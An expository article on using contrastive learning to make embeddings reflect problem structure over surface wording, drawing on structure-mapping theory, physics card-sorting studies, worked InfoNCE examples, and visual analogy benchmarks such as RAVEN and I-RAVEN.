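# Contrastive learning for separating structural from surface similarity in model representations

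## Surface similarity, structural similarity and contrastive training

Contrastive learning trains a neural network by comparing inputs. The network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Training adjusts the network so that inputs the trainer has paired as alike have embeddings close together, and other inputs have embeddings further apart. Engineers mostly use the method to capture similarity in topic or appearance, for instance to match a search query to a page on the same subject. Since 2019, a smaller body of research has tried it on a less visible kind of similarity, such as that between two problems that are solved the same way but share hardly any words.

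Three short word problems show the difficulty.

- Anchor: A baker divides 24 rolls equally among 6 bags. How many rolls go into each bag?
- Structural twin: A runner covers 45 kilometres in 5 equal stages. How long is each stage?
- Near-miss: A baker has 24 rolls and puts 6 of them in a bag. How many rolls are left over?

The anchor, the problem to which the others are compared, has the equation x = a ÷ b. The runner's problem has the same equation with different numbers. The near-miss has the same baker, rolls, bag and numbers as the anchor, but its equation is x = a − b. A pupil who relies on these surface similarities will divide again and answer 4 instead of 18.

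Surface similarity is likeness in wording, objects, topic or appearance. Structural similarity is likeness in the relations, equations or steps that determine how to solve a problem. The anchor is very similar to the near-miss on the surface, but it shares its structure with its twin, which differs on the surface. How much structure two problems share depends on how finely one describes them. On a coarse description, all three problems are one-step arithmetic, while on a very fine one, sharing out rolls and cutting up a route might count as different structures. A study has to fix a level of description, such as the equation, the physical law or the algorithm, and its results hold for that level.

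### Shared attributes and shared relations

Psychologists drew this distinction for human analogy long before anyone applied it to embeddings. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, divided what people know about a situation into attributes and relations. An attribute describes one object, as in LARGE(x), while a relation connects two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). She claimed that an analogy carries over relations rather than attributes. In 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4, for example, only the relation "twice as great as" matters, not how many features 3 shares with 2. The analogy 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400 is just as good, although by most accounts 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

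The theory describes the mapping as a series of operations, which the old comparison of the atom to the solar system illustrates. A listener pairs the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron. The listener ignores attributes, so nobody infers that the nucleus is yellow, but carries relations over where possible. Because the planet revolves around the sun, the listener infers that the electron revolves around the nucleus. "More massive than" carries over and "hotter than" does not, even though the two relations have the same form. Gentner explained this by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, force, distance and motion constrain one another in any system with a central force, and temperature plays no part in it. Such relations are connected by relations between relations, such as "the attraction causes the revolving".

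Crossing the two kinds of likeness gives four sorts of comparison, and the baker's problem has a counterpart for each. The names are Gentner's.

| | Same relations | Different relations |
|---|---|---|
| Similar objects | Literal similarity: another baker shares out 30 buns among 5 trays | Mere appearance: the near-miss |
| Different objects | Analogy: the runner's stages | Anomaly: a tank holds 30 litres and rain adds 12 |

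Gentner treated literal similarity and analogy as a continuum, and she set mere-appearance matches aside because they explain so little. These matches matter most when training an embedding, because they are where a network that relies on surface similarity makes its mistakes. Structure-mapping starts from a description that already separates attributes from relations, but an embedding has no such labels, so it will reflect relations more than attributes only if something in the training causes it to.

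People find this difficult too. Gentner's encyclopedia entry *Analogy* (2025) reviews experiments in which participants memorized a set of cases and later met new ones. They mostly recalled old cases that looked like the new one and missed those that matched it only in relations. Critics objected that such memory tasks are artificial, and showed that people produce many more analogies when they have to persuade somebody. But people in a persuasion task may invent analogies on the spot instead of recalling them. Trench and Minervino (2015) avoided this problem by using popular films that participants had already seen. 70% of participants retrieved the film and used it in their argument when a new scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30% when the scenario was analogous but looked different.

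The same entry notes that surface similarity can be useful because, in ordinary life, it often goes together with relational similarity. A neural network can exploit the same correlation. If most problems about sharing out rolls are division problems, a network that attends only to rolls will be right most of the time, and ordinary test data will not reveal that it ignores the structure.

### The card-sorting study and its replications

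The best-known experiment on the subject comes from physics teaching. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) typed 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook onto cards. They asked eight experts and eight novices to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without using pencil and paper. The experts were advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The two groups made almost the same number of piles, with averages of 8.4 for the experts and 8.6 for the novices, but the experts took longer, at 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the novices.

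Novices and experts grouped different problems together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven paired two problems about blocks on an inclined plane. Six of the eight experts paired problems with no visible resemblance, explaining that conservation of energy would solve both. Chi and colleagues concluded that novices sort by "surface structure" (the objects, the physics terms in the text and the physical layout) and experts by "deep structure" (the physical law that applies).

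Textbook problems leave some doubt about this, because the same objects and laws tend to appear together. So the team built another 20 problems that roughly crossed objects with laws. One near-miss pair is word for word the same up to the final question. A man lowers himself on a rope that runs over a pulley to a lighter block. One version asks for the tension in the rope, which calls for Newton's force laws, and the other asks for his speed when he hits the ground, which calls for energy principles. However, the results for this set come from only four people. A novice grouped the problems by object, and also filed two momentum problems under "Conservation of Energy" because their text mentioned energy. A graduate student grouped them by law, with four problems out of place. A professor differed from the researchers' classification on one problem, and a fourth-year undergraduate mixed objects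 and laws, making piles such as force problems that involve springs.

Later attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data* (Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer, 2012) describes one by Veldhuis with 94 introductory students and 20 professors. Veldhuis could draw no conclusion from two sets of ordinary problems. He also used two sets laid out as a grid, in which each problem combined one surface feature with one principle. The professors did sort these by principle, but the novices' behaviour was more complicated than sorting by surface features.

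Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, tested a far larger group of 403 introductory students, 21 graduate students and 7 faculty members. The performance of students in the calculus-based course overlapped heavily with that of the graduate students, who would have counted as experts in the 1981 study. The faculty did much better than the graduate students. *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (Mason and Singh, 2016) compares the category names used by the 1981 novices and later students. Half of the 1981 novices had a category for inclined planes, compared with 18 to 24% of the later students. Between 18 and 38% of the later students had a category for Newton's second law, compared with none of the 1981 novices.

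Some of that gap may come from the materials. Only seven of the original problems survive, and the new sets had fewer ramps and pulleys. But on those seven problems, 19% of the students used inclined planes as a category and 18% used Newton's laws, so the materials can't account for the whole gap. The later students were also taking the course at the time, while the 1981 volunteers may not have been. Eight people is also a very small group from which to generalize about novices.

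Wolf and colleagues ran their own sorting experiment with 18 professors, 23 novices and 50 problems. They measured the distance between two people's sorts as the number of links between problems that must be added or removed to turn one sort into the other. The largest source of variation was between "stackers", who make a few big piles, and "spreaders", who make many small ones, and it was unrelated to expertise. Expertise was the second largest source. They also report that, according to an informal survey of physics education researchers, most attempts to replicate the 1981 result fail and go unpublished. In their own continuing work, some subsets of problems sharply separated experts from novices, but many others did not separate them at all.

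Surface features can mislead experts too. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would have similar solutions. The experts relied mainly on deep structure, but shared surface features still clearly worsened their judgements.

The distinction between surface and structural similarity holds up reasonably well in this work, but the neat division of people into two types does not. For work on neural networks, the more useful lesson is that whether a sorter seems to go by structure depends heavily on which problems are in the set. A set that does not cross surface features with structure may not reveal which one the sorter uses. The structural label can also be a matter of judgement. Some of the 20 crossed problems could be solved using either forces or energy,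 and Chi's team listed each under the law that gave the simplest or most elegant solution. When Mason and Singh asked physics faculty whether elegance should count, they disagreed, and the two researchers did not pursue that part of the study.

### Embeddings, cosine similarity and two losses

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of n numbers, with n usually in the hundreds or thousands. A network computes it from the input by means of its weights, the adjustable numbers that training changes. There is usually no single entry for "baker" or for "division". Researchers therefore look at which inputs lie near which, and the usual measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

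cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ². The cosine ranges from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction, and is 0 for vectors at right angles. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one of them doesn't change the cosine, because it depends only on direction.

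Training changes the network's weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the embeddings are arranged. A contrastive loss compares an anchor with a positive (an input that should be near the anchor) and at least one negative (an input that should be farther away). A hard negative is one that the network has trouble telling from the positive, typically because it already lies close to the anchor. A near-miss is a hard negative that shares the anchor's surface but has a different structure.

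The triplet margin loss uses one negative at a time:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

L is the loss; a, p and n are the embeddings of the anchor, the positive and the negative; d is a distance, such as 1 minus the cosine similarity; and m is the margin, the minimum gap required between the two distances. When the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is, the loss is zero and the triplet does not affect the weights.

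Suppose an untrained network gives the runner's problem a cosine of 0.40 to the anchor, the near-miss 0.80 and the unrelated problem about the tank 0.05. We would expect this order from a network that relies on wording. With a margin of 0.20, the triplet with the near-miss has a loss of 0.60 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60. For the triplet with the tank, the result is 0.60 − 0.95 + 0.20 = −0.15, which the formula sets to zero, so the network learns nothing from it.

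InfoNCE, the usual contrastive loss today, compares the positive with a whole set of negatives at once:

L = −ln( exp(s₊/τ) / ( exp(s₊/τ) + Σ exp(sₖ/τ) ) )

In this formula, s₊ is the cosine between the anchor and the positive, sₖ is the cosine between the anchor and negative number k, and Σ adds up the terms for all K negatives. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the given power, and ln is the natural logarithm. The temperature τ is a positive number that the trainer chooses. The fraction is the positive's share of the total score, and one can read it as the probability of picking the positive from the K + 1 candidates. A share of 1 gives a loss of 0. If every candidate has the same cosine, the loss is ln(K + 1), about 1.10 with two negatives, and a higher loss is worse than guessing.

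### The same cosines with and without the near-miss

With τ = 0.1 and the runner's problem (the twin) as the positive, dividing the three cosines above by τ gives exponents of 4 for the twin, 8 for the near-miss and 0.5 for the tank. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2,981 and 1.6. The twin's share is 54.6 out of 3,037.2, or 0.018, so the loss is 4.02. Without the near-miss, the share rises to 54.6 out of 56.2, or 0.97, and the loss falls to 0.03.

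| Situation | Twin | Near-miss | Unrelated | InfoNCE loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss among the negatives | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 4.02 |
| Near-miss left out | 0.40 | not used | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| After training has swapped the first two cosines | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The network in the second row is the same as the one in the first, and it still puts the baker's subtraction problem twice as close to the anchor, by cosine, as the runner's division problem. Yet its loss is almost as low as that of the network in the third row, which orders the two problems correctly. The loss alone therefore doesn't show whether a network groups problems by story or by equation.

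The slope of the loss shows how strongly training pushes or pulls each example. For a negative, the slope with respect to its cosine is its share of the total divided by τ. In the first row, the near-miss has a share of 0.98 and the tank has a share of 0.0005, so the near-miss receives more than 99.9% of the push away from the anchor. The pull on the twin is about 9.8. If the near-miss is left out of the negatives, that pull drops to 0.29 and nothing pushes the near-miss away. A low temperature concentrates training on the closest negatives. At τ = 1, the first row's loss would be 1.16 and the tank would receive about a third of the push.

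Adding more negatives doesn't solve the problem by itself. The negatives are commonly the other items in the same training batch, most of which are unrelated to the anchor. A thousand problems like the tank, each at a cosine of 0.05, would raise the loss in the second row to 3.44 and pull the twin much closer. But the sum would still have no term for the near-miss, so the network could lower the loss while keeping the baker's two problems close together. A random batch may also contain other division problems, which the loss would push away from the anchor even though they should be close to it.

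Positives can make the task too easy in the same way. If the positive is a light rewording of the anchor with a cosine of 0.90, and the tank is the only negative, the loss starts at 0.0002. The network can already solve the task from wording alone, so training gives it almost no incentive to represent the division. Contrastive training is known to suppress one predictive feature in favour of an easier one.

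Training with near-misses can also lead a network to the opposite shortcut. If every positive has a different story from the anchor and every negative has the same one, a network could do well with the rule "different objects, therefore close", which still relies on surface features. It would give the runner a similarity of 0.80, the near-miss 0.40 and the water tank 0.80, since a water tank is also not a bakery. With near-misses as the only negatives, the loss would be 0.02, as good as in the third row of the table. Adding the tank back to the negatives raises the loss to 0.70. The unrelated problem, which looked useless earlier, therefore rules out the reversed shortcut, and a sound training set needs both kinds of negatives. This is the same design as Veldhuis's grid, used for training instead of testing.

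### Three questions to ask of each study

A low contrastive loss therefore shows little about whether a model separates structural from surface similarity, so later studies need other evidence. Three questions help distinguish what each study found.

One way to test whether the embedding groups problems by structure is to count how many of each problem's nearest neighbours share its equation or method. The count is informative only if the pool contains near-misses, problems that look similar but differ in structure, so that a network relying on surface similarity would fail. A pool of unrelated problems repeats the case in the second row of the table.

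A network trained to match problems about bakers with problems about runners can learn that those topics go together, yet fail to group them with a problem about electrical resistors that has the same structure. An out-of-distribution test, which uses wordings or domains absent from the training data, shows whether the network has learned the relation or only a list of equivalent topics. Changing a few names and numbers is a much weaker test than changing the domain, and papers differ in which of the two they call "generalisation".

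Arranging a model's embeddings neatly may not help it solve more problems, and good behaviour does not prove that the embeddings are neatly arranged. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) describes a run in which OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking received 60 multiple-choice questions from two final exams, along with the sorting instruction from the 1981 study, and produced categories that were "not novice-like". This result comes from one model's written answer about one set of ordinary exam questions, and it does not show how the model's internal vectors were arranged. When a study reports better answers after contrastive training, the fair comparison is with the same model trained on the same problems without the contrastive loss, because extra practice on the problems could produce the gain on its own.

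## Visual analogy puzzles with plausible wrong answers, 2019 to 2021

An early experiment on visual puzzles came close to this fair comparison. In *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind trained neural networks on multiple-choice questions made of simple pictures. They kept the network, the loss and the number of training questions the same and changed only the wrong answers. In one version the wrong answers were random, and in the other each wrong answer was the right answer to a different analogy. The team called the second version "learning analogies by contrasting".

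### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle has two rows of panels. The top row, the source, has three panels that show a relation in one domain (a visual property, such as the number of shapes). The bottom row, the target, has two panels, usually in another domain, such as the colour of lines. The network has to choose a third panel from four candidates so that the bottom row shows the same relation. The puzzles use four relations (progression, AND, OR and XOR) and seven domains: the type and colour of lines, and the type, colour, size, quantity and position of shapes. Each domain has ten possible values.

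Suppose the first source panel contains circles and squares, the second contains squares and triangles, and the third contains only squares. The relation is AND, because the third panel contains only what the first two share. In the target row, the first panel has light grey and mid-grey lines, and the second has mid-grey and black lines. The right answer is a panel with only mid-grey lines, which looks nothing like the squares in the source. A panel with all three colours would be right if the relation were OR, and one with light grey and black lines would be right if it were XOR, which keeps whatever occurs in exactly one of the first two panels.

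In ordinary training, the wrong answers have random values from the target domain. In this example, one might show dark grey lines, a colour that occurs in neither target panel. That answer involves the right attribute, line colour, but usually completes no relation. In contrasting training, the wrong answers would be panels like the OR and XOR ones above, which fit the target row and differ from the right answer only in the relation they complete.

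Random wrong answers can let a network solve a puzzle without looking at the top row, by choosing the only candidate that makes the bottom row regular. To test this, Hill and colleagues trained a "source-blind" network that never received the source panels in the top row. After long training on ordinary questions, it reached 97% accuracy, so those questions hardly required an analogy. With contrasting questions, it reached only 32%, a little above the 25% expected from guessing.

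This method contrasts the answer choices with one another. A small image network turns each panel into an embedding. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, then takes in the three source panels, the two target panels and one candidate, and produces a score for that candidate. It does this separately for each of the four candidates. The loss has the same form as InfoNCE with three negatives, but the scores are not cosines between embeddings, and the loss does not pull together puzzles that share a relation. The team pointed out that their wrong answers could be combined with a triplet loss, but they did not try it.

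### Results on new pairings, domains and values

Each network trained on 600,000 questions and faced test sets of 100,000. The tests withheld different things from training:

- **New pairings.** For each target domain, the team withheld one source domain. The network had met both domains, but never an analogy from the one to the other. On contrasting test questions, contrasting training led to 83% accuracy and ordinary training to 58%.
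- **Unseen target domains.** Line type and shape colour did not appear in training at all. The scores were about 80% and 60%.
- **Interpolated values.** The team withheld every second value in each domain, such as every second shade of grey. The scores were 93% and 45%.
- **Extrapolated values.** The team withheld the upper five values, so the test had darker, larger or more numerous objects than any in training. A network trained on a mixture of both kinds of question scored 62%, and one with ordinary training scored 43%.

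These figures are from the main text, and the table in the appendix differs slightly. In the table, the gap for new pairings is wider, and the 62% on extrapolated values is listed under contrasting training alone, with 56% for the mixture. The table also includes scores on ordinary test questions, which are less favorable to the method. The percentages below are all from the appendix.

| New at test | Test questions | Contrasting training | Ordinary training | Mixed training |
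|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing of domains | Contrasting | 87 | 48 | 88 |
| | Ordinary | 70 | 82 | 79 |
| Target domain (shape colour) | Contrasting | 78 | 50 | 80 |
| | Ordinary | 51 | 61 | 58 |
| Target domain (line type) | Contrasting | 76 | 45 | 75 |
| | Ordinary | 50 | 57 | 54 |
| Interpolated values | Contrasting | 93 | 45 | 89 |
| | Ordinary | 65 | 89 | 87 |
| Extrapolated values | Contrasting | 62 | 43 | 56 |
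| | Ordinary | 45 | 44 | 39 |

On contrasting questions, contrasting training beats ordinary training every time, and mixed training does about as well or slightly worse. The gain on unseen target domains is the most impressive, because the network chose the right panel three times out of four without having trained on relations expressed in line types. But the domains are somewhat related. The team noted that a network may process shape colour with some of the same feature detectors it uses for line colour.

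On ordinary questions, contrasting training does worse in four of the five tests. The paper describes the deficit on unseen domains as "somewhat worse", which is fair for a gap of 7 to 10 points, but the gap on interpolated values is 24 points. A network that had learned the analogy would read the relation in the top row and look for the panel that completes it. It should find ordinary questions at least as easy as those with plausible wrong answers, because the other panels in an ordinary question usually complete nothing. One likely explanation is that the network learned to tell four relations apart but never learned how to handle a panel that fits none of them. The baker's puzzle has the same problem when the water tank is left out and the only negatives are near-misses.

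The results of mixed training support this explanation. A network trained on both kinds of wrong answer scored 89% on contrasting questions and 87% on ordinary ones when the values were interpolated. Each score was close to that of the better of the two networks trained on only one kind. Mixed training did not help with extrapolated values, where the mixed network scored lowest of the three on ordinary questions.

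The advantage did not depend on one design of network. The team repeated the test on new pairings with four designs, ten networks of each, and an equal mixture of contrasting and ordinary test questions. Contrasting training raised the average for all four. The recurrent network rose from 79% to 90%, and a relation network, a design that compares panels in pairs, rose from 72% to 95%. (The appendix figures for the recurrent network would average out at 65% and 79%, so the two sets of numbers disagree on the level but not on the direction.)

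The standard deviation of the relation network's score across different random starting weights was 21 points after ordinary training, compared with less than 2 after contrasting training. Some of the ordinarily trained networks must have reached a solution that carried over well, depending only on their starting weights. The training questions did not favor that solution over the shortcut.

The team also measured the distances between clusters of the recurrent network's internal states, using the 64 numbers it held just before it received the candidate. The largest possible distance is 8. After contrasting training, the clusters for different relations were 5.2 apart on average, compared with 4.4 after ordinary training. The clusters for different domains were 1.8 apart, compared with 2.0. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the standard deviations are around 2, far larger than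 the shifts of 0.8 and 0.2. Even after ordinary training, the relations were further apart than the domains. The accuracy scores are much stronger evidence than these distances.

### A second network that proposes the wrong answers

Building contrasting questions requires knowing which relations exist. This is easy in a puzzle generator but hard almost everywhere else. Hill and colleagues therefore tried to find good wrong answers automatically, on a simpler task that used numbers instead of pictures.

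In this task, each object is a list of whole numbers, and each position in the list stands for a domain, such as size or intensity. The relations are six functions of a set: the minimum, the maximum, the positions of the minimum and the maximum, the sum, and the range. If the source shows a set of objects and its smallest size, the network has to pick the smallest intensity in the target set. A contrasting wrong answer would be the largest intensity or the sum. Positions that a question does not use contain zeros, so the relevant domain is easy to find. The hard part is transferring the function between two domains that the network has never had to connect.

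| How the training got its wrong answers | Accuracy on new pairings |
|---|---|
| Computed with one of the other functions | 89% |
| Highest-scoring wrong answers from a random pool | 77% |
| Proposed by a second network | 62% |
| Same random pool, without answers that happen to fit another function | 43% |
| Random | 25% |

Trained with random wrong answers, the network scored 25% on this test, no better than guessing. The second row shows a form of hard-negative mining, in which the team generated many random answers, had the network score them all, and trained it only on the ones it rated highest. Accuracy reached 77%, but fell to 43% when the team removed every random answer that fit one of the other functions by chance. Wrong answers that confused the network were therefore more useful than random ones, but most of the gain came from those that fit a competing relation.

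The third method uses a second network to propose wrong answers, so it doesn't rely on chance or a list of functions. This network is built like the first but receives only the target set. It is trained to propose answers that the first network scores highly, while the first network is trained to prefer the right answer. The method reached 62%, well short of the hand-made version, but the team did not give the second network any definition of a relation. They also warned that random guessing would be less likely to produce good wrong answers for real images, because a random picture rarely resembles anything in the data. They did not try the second network on images.

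### CoPINet and the flaw in RAVEN

Later in 2019, Zhang, Jia and colleagues built the contrast into the network itself in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*. They objected that the DeepMind approach needed access to how the data was generated, and wanted a method that would work without it. Their network, CoPINet, was built for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of puzzle found in intelligence tests. The solver sees a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing, works out the rules that govern the rows, and chooses the missing panel from eight candidates. The main dataset they used, RAVEN, has 70,000 such puzzles in seven layouts, with 42,000 of the puzzles set aside for training.

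CoPINet fills the gap with each candidate in turn and computes features of each completed grid. Its contrast module then applies

contrast(F_a) = F_a − h(Σ F_a′)

where F_a stands for the features of the grid completed with candidate a, the sum runs over all eight candidates, and h is a learned function that summarizes what they have in common. After the subtraction, mostly what sets each candidate apart remains. The loss is also contrastive in a loose sense. It pushes the score of the right answer above a fixed baseline and the scores of the wrong answers below it. A third component guesses which rules apply and passes its guess to the contrast module.

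On RAVEN, CoPINet answered 91.42% of the test puzzles correctly, compared with 84.41% for people, who had no comparable training. Removing the rule-guessing component lowered the score to 90.04%, and also switching to an ordinary loss lowered it to 86.16%. Removing the contrast module as well lowered it to 20.75%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that an explicit contrasting mechanism was arguably crucial to reasoning in both machines and humans.

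A few months later, *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Hu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) suggested a different reason for the collapse. Each wrong answer in RAVEN differs from the right one in a single attribute. Suppose the right answer is a large black pentagon. The wrong answers might then include a small black pentagon, a large grey pentagon and a large black circle. Most of the candidates are large, most are black and most are pentagons, so anyone who picks the most common size, colour and shape will find the right answer without seeing the grid.

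To test whether networks were choosing answers by their most common attribute values, Hu and colleagues trained two networks, CoPINet and one built on the standard image network ResNet, on the eight candidate answers alone. They then repaired the answer sets and trained both networks again. For each puzzle in the repaired dataset, called I-RAVEN, they chose three attributes of the correct answer, picked one alternative value for each, and used all eight combinations of the original and alternative values. Half of the candidates might be large and half small, or half black and half grey, so neither value of a changed attribute is more common than the other.

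| Network | What it sees | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPINet | Question and answers | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| CoPINet | Answers only | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| ResNet | Question and answers | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ResNet | Answers only | 71.9% | 12.2% |

On the original puzzles, both networks did better without the question than with it. Without the question, CoPINet also beat the human score by about ten points. On the repaired puzzles, the networks did roughly no better than guessing without the question, as they should, and CoPINet's accuracy with the question fell by half.

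The contrast module is well suited to exploiting this flaw because it compares each candidate with a summary of all eight, which helps it find the most typical one. Without the module, the network scores each candidate separately and can't identify the most common values. The drop to 20.75% is therefore not evidence about relations. The module may still be useful. It had raised accuracy from 42.10% to 51.04% on PGM, a larger set of matrix puzzles with different answer sets, and 46.1% on I-RAVEN is well above chance. But *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) uses CoPINet as its example of a specialized model that may have overfitted one problem.

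Each of RAVEN's wrong answers was also a near-miss, differing from the right answer in a single attribute and breaking a rule of the grid. But the set as a whole revealed the right answer, because all seven wrong answers were variations on it. Anyone who makes hard negatives by editing the positive runs this risk. This is easy to check by hiding the question and training again, as the DeepMind team had done with the source row.

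Hu and colleagues also built a network that avoids the problem by design. It computes one embedding for the rule shared by the first two rows and another for the rule produced by completing the third row with a given candidate. It picks the candidate whose rule embedding has the largest dot product with that of the first two rows. The training loss is InfoNCE with dot products in place of cosines and a temperature of 1, so this is contrastive learning of embeddings in the full sense. At test time the network scores each candidate separately, so it can't find the answer by comparing the candidates with one another. It reached 60.7% on RAVEN and 60.8% on I-RAVEN, which suggests that RAVEN's answer sets didn't help it.

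### Grouping whole puzzles by their rules

All of these methods compare different answers to the same puzzle. Two 2020 papers also compared different puzzles, which is closer to the task of placing the baker's problem near the runner's.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Visual Reasoning with Meta-analogical Contrastive Learning*, replaced a random panel of the grid with noise and trained the network to represent the damaged and intact puzzles similarly, because both followed the same rule. They applied a similar loss to pairs of different puzzles of the same type. Added to CoPINet, the method raised accuracy on RAVEN from 91.42% to 93.06%. With only 651 training puzzles, the gain was larger, from 40.34% to 48.09%. A variant also trained to reconstruct the panels reached 61.95%, although it used batches of 2 puzzles instead of 32. All these scores come from the original RAVEN,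 on which CoPINet can reach 94.2% without seeing the question, so we can't tell from them whether the network got better at finding rules or at comparing answers.

In *Multi-Label Contrastive Learning for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2020) used the repaired puzzles, which gave a more informative test. Their loss treats two correctly completed grids as a positive pair if they share at least one rule. The negatives include the other grids in the batch and, for each grid, the seven versions with a wrong answer filled in. A second loss trains the network to predict the rules. They then froze the network and fitted a simple linear scorer to choose the answers, so its accuracy depends heavily on what the embeddings contain.

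With CoPINet, accuracy on the repaired puzzles was 44.8% with ordinary training and 57.1% with the combined method. Some of that gain could have come from the rule labels, which ordinary training does not use, so Małkiński and Mańdziuk also tried ordinary training with the rule-naming loss added. Accuracy was then 46.8%, so the contrastive part added about ten points. With a stronger network called SCL, the contrastive part did not help. Accuracy was 82.8% with ordinary training, 95.9% with the rule labels added, and 95.7% with the combined method. Rotating and rearranging the training images raised the combined method to 96.8%, but the comparison runs did not use these changes.

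They also tested parts of the method separately, again with SCL. With the contrastive loss alone, accuracy was 35.3%, less than half that of ordinary training. They suspected that without the rule-naming loss the network relied too much on how similar the grids looked. They did not test this explanation, but it is plausible because a grid that shares one rule with another may also share its layout and shapes. With the rule-naming loss alone, accuracy was 46.7%. When they kept both losses and dropped only the wrongly completed grids from the negatives, it was 58.0%. The network could then distinguish grids with different rules, but it had not been trained to distinguish a correct grid from a nearly correct one.

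PGM has separate test sets for particular things withheld from training. The combined method raised accuracy on interpolated values to 70.9%, from 55.8% with ordinary training. But accuracy was only 16.1% when the test applied rules to line types not paired with those rules in training, and 12.8% for shape colours, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The same networks scored 86.1% and 94.1% on puzzles like those in training. The other training methods also failed on these two sets. Hill's networks had scored far higher on unseen domains, although they chose from four candidates instead of eight, possibly because many of their training questions required them to carry a relation from one domain to another, while a matrix puzzle applies its rules to the same properties in every row.

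### Children and networks on aligned pairs

Hill's group took the idea of contrasting partly from research on human learning. According to structure-mapping theory, people learn from comparing two things when they can line up the parts of one with the parts of the other. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tested whether such alignment affects learning in the same way in children and in a network with a contrastive loss.

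Twenty-four children aged five to seven learned the names of made-up objects, such as "modi". Each category had a defining size, shape or surface pattern, which are attributes in Gentner's sense, not relations. The children saw six pairs of objects, with labels on one, three or all six of the pairs. When a pair contrasted a modi with something else, the two objects differed only in the defining feature in the high-alignment version, like a near-miss, and in other ways too in the low-alignment version. Pairs of two modis instead had different colours in the high-alignment version, so that the defining feature stood out, and the same colour in the low-alignment version. The network processed the two halves of each picture with the same weights, and its contrastive loss treated two objects of the same category as a positive pair. Qiu and Leong trained it with 20 different random seeds.

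| Defining feature | Alignment | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Network, 1 label | Network, 6 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | High | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size | Low | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Shape | High | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape | Low | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern | High | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern | Low | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |

Low alignment lowered the children's accuracy by about 20 percentage points overall. The drop was largest for size, and there was no reliable effect on shape, which the children learned easily regardless. Extra labels did not reliably help the children once Qiu and Leong accounted for feature and alignment. Alignment had no reliable overall effect on the network, but it did affect shape, the hardest feature for the network to learn. Going from one label to six raised the network's accuracy on shape from 53%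 to 80% with well-aligned pairs but had no effect with poorly aligned ones. The network learned size almost perfectly from either kind of pair.

The two columns of scores are not strictly comparable. The children's score counts how many of the six category members they picked out, while the network's also counts the objects it had to reject. The network also received more information, because for unlabelled pairs the experimenter only told the children to look, while the network's loss still used whether the two objects belonged together. The differences within each column are safer to interpret, and they suggest that near-miss pairs help a contrastive network most when it would not easily learn the feature it needs on its own.

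## When contrastive training learns the easier feature, 2020 to 2024

Qiu and Leong's network learned size from almost any pairs but had trouble with shape. Contrastive networks often have this kind of preference. When several features would each help identify the positive, a network may learn the easiest one and ignore the others. Researchers call this feature suppression. Learning any feature that an anchor shares with its positive but with few of its negatives will lower the InfoNCE loss, even if that feature has nothing to do with how to solve a problem.

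### How far a surface code lowers the loss

Suppose a batch contains 256 word problems, and the positive for each is a light rewording that keeps the setting. The network has to pick the right rewording from 256 candidates (the positive and 255 negatives), so guessing gives a loss of ln 256, or 5.55. Suppose also that the setting is a random 8-bit code, with each bit recording a yes-or-no fact such as whether the problem mentions food or a vehicle. There are then 2⁸ = 256 equally common settings.

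A network that embeds only the setting gives a cosine of 1 to the positive and to any negative with the same setting. At a very low temperature the remaining negatives add almost nothing to the sum, so an anchor with M matching negatives has a loss of ln(1 + M). About 37% of anchors have no match and a loss of 0. Another 37% have one match and a loss of 0.69, 18% have two and a loss of 1.10, and a few have more. The average loss is 0.57, so the network has removed nine-tenths of the loss without representing any arithmetic operation.

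| Bits in the surface code | Possible settings | Loss of a network that embeds only the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5.55 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.80 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.57 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.003 |

With 16 bits, only about one anchor in 260 has a match. For the others, the positive already has nearly all of the total score, so the gradient is almost zero. Learning to represent the equations as well could lower the network's loss by only 0.003. Larger batches help only slowly, because each extra bit doubles the number of settings, so the batch must also double to keep matches as frequent.

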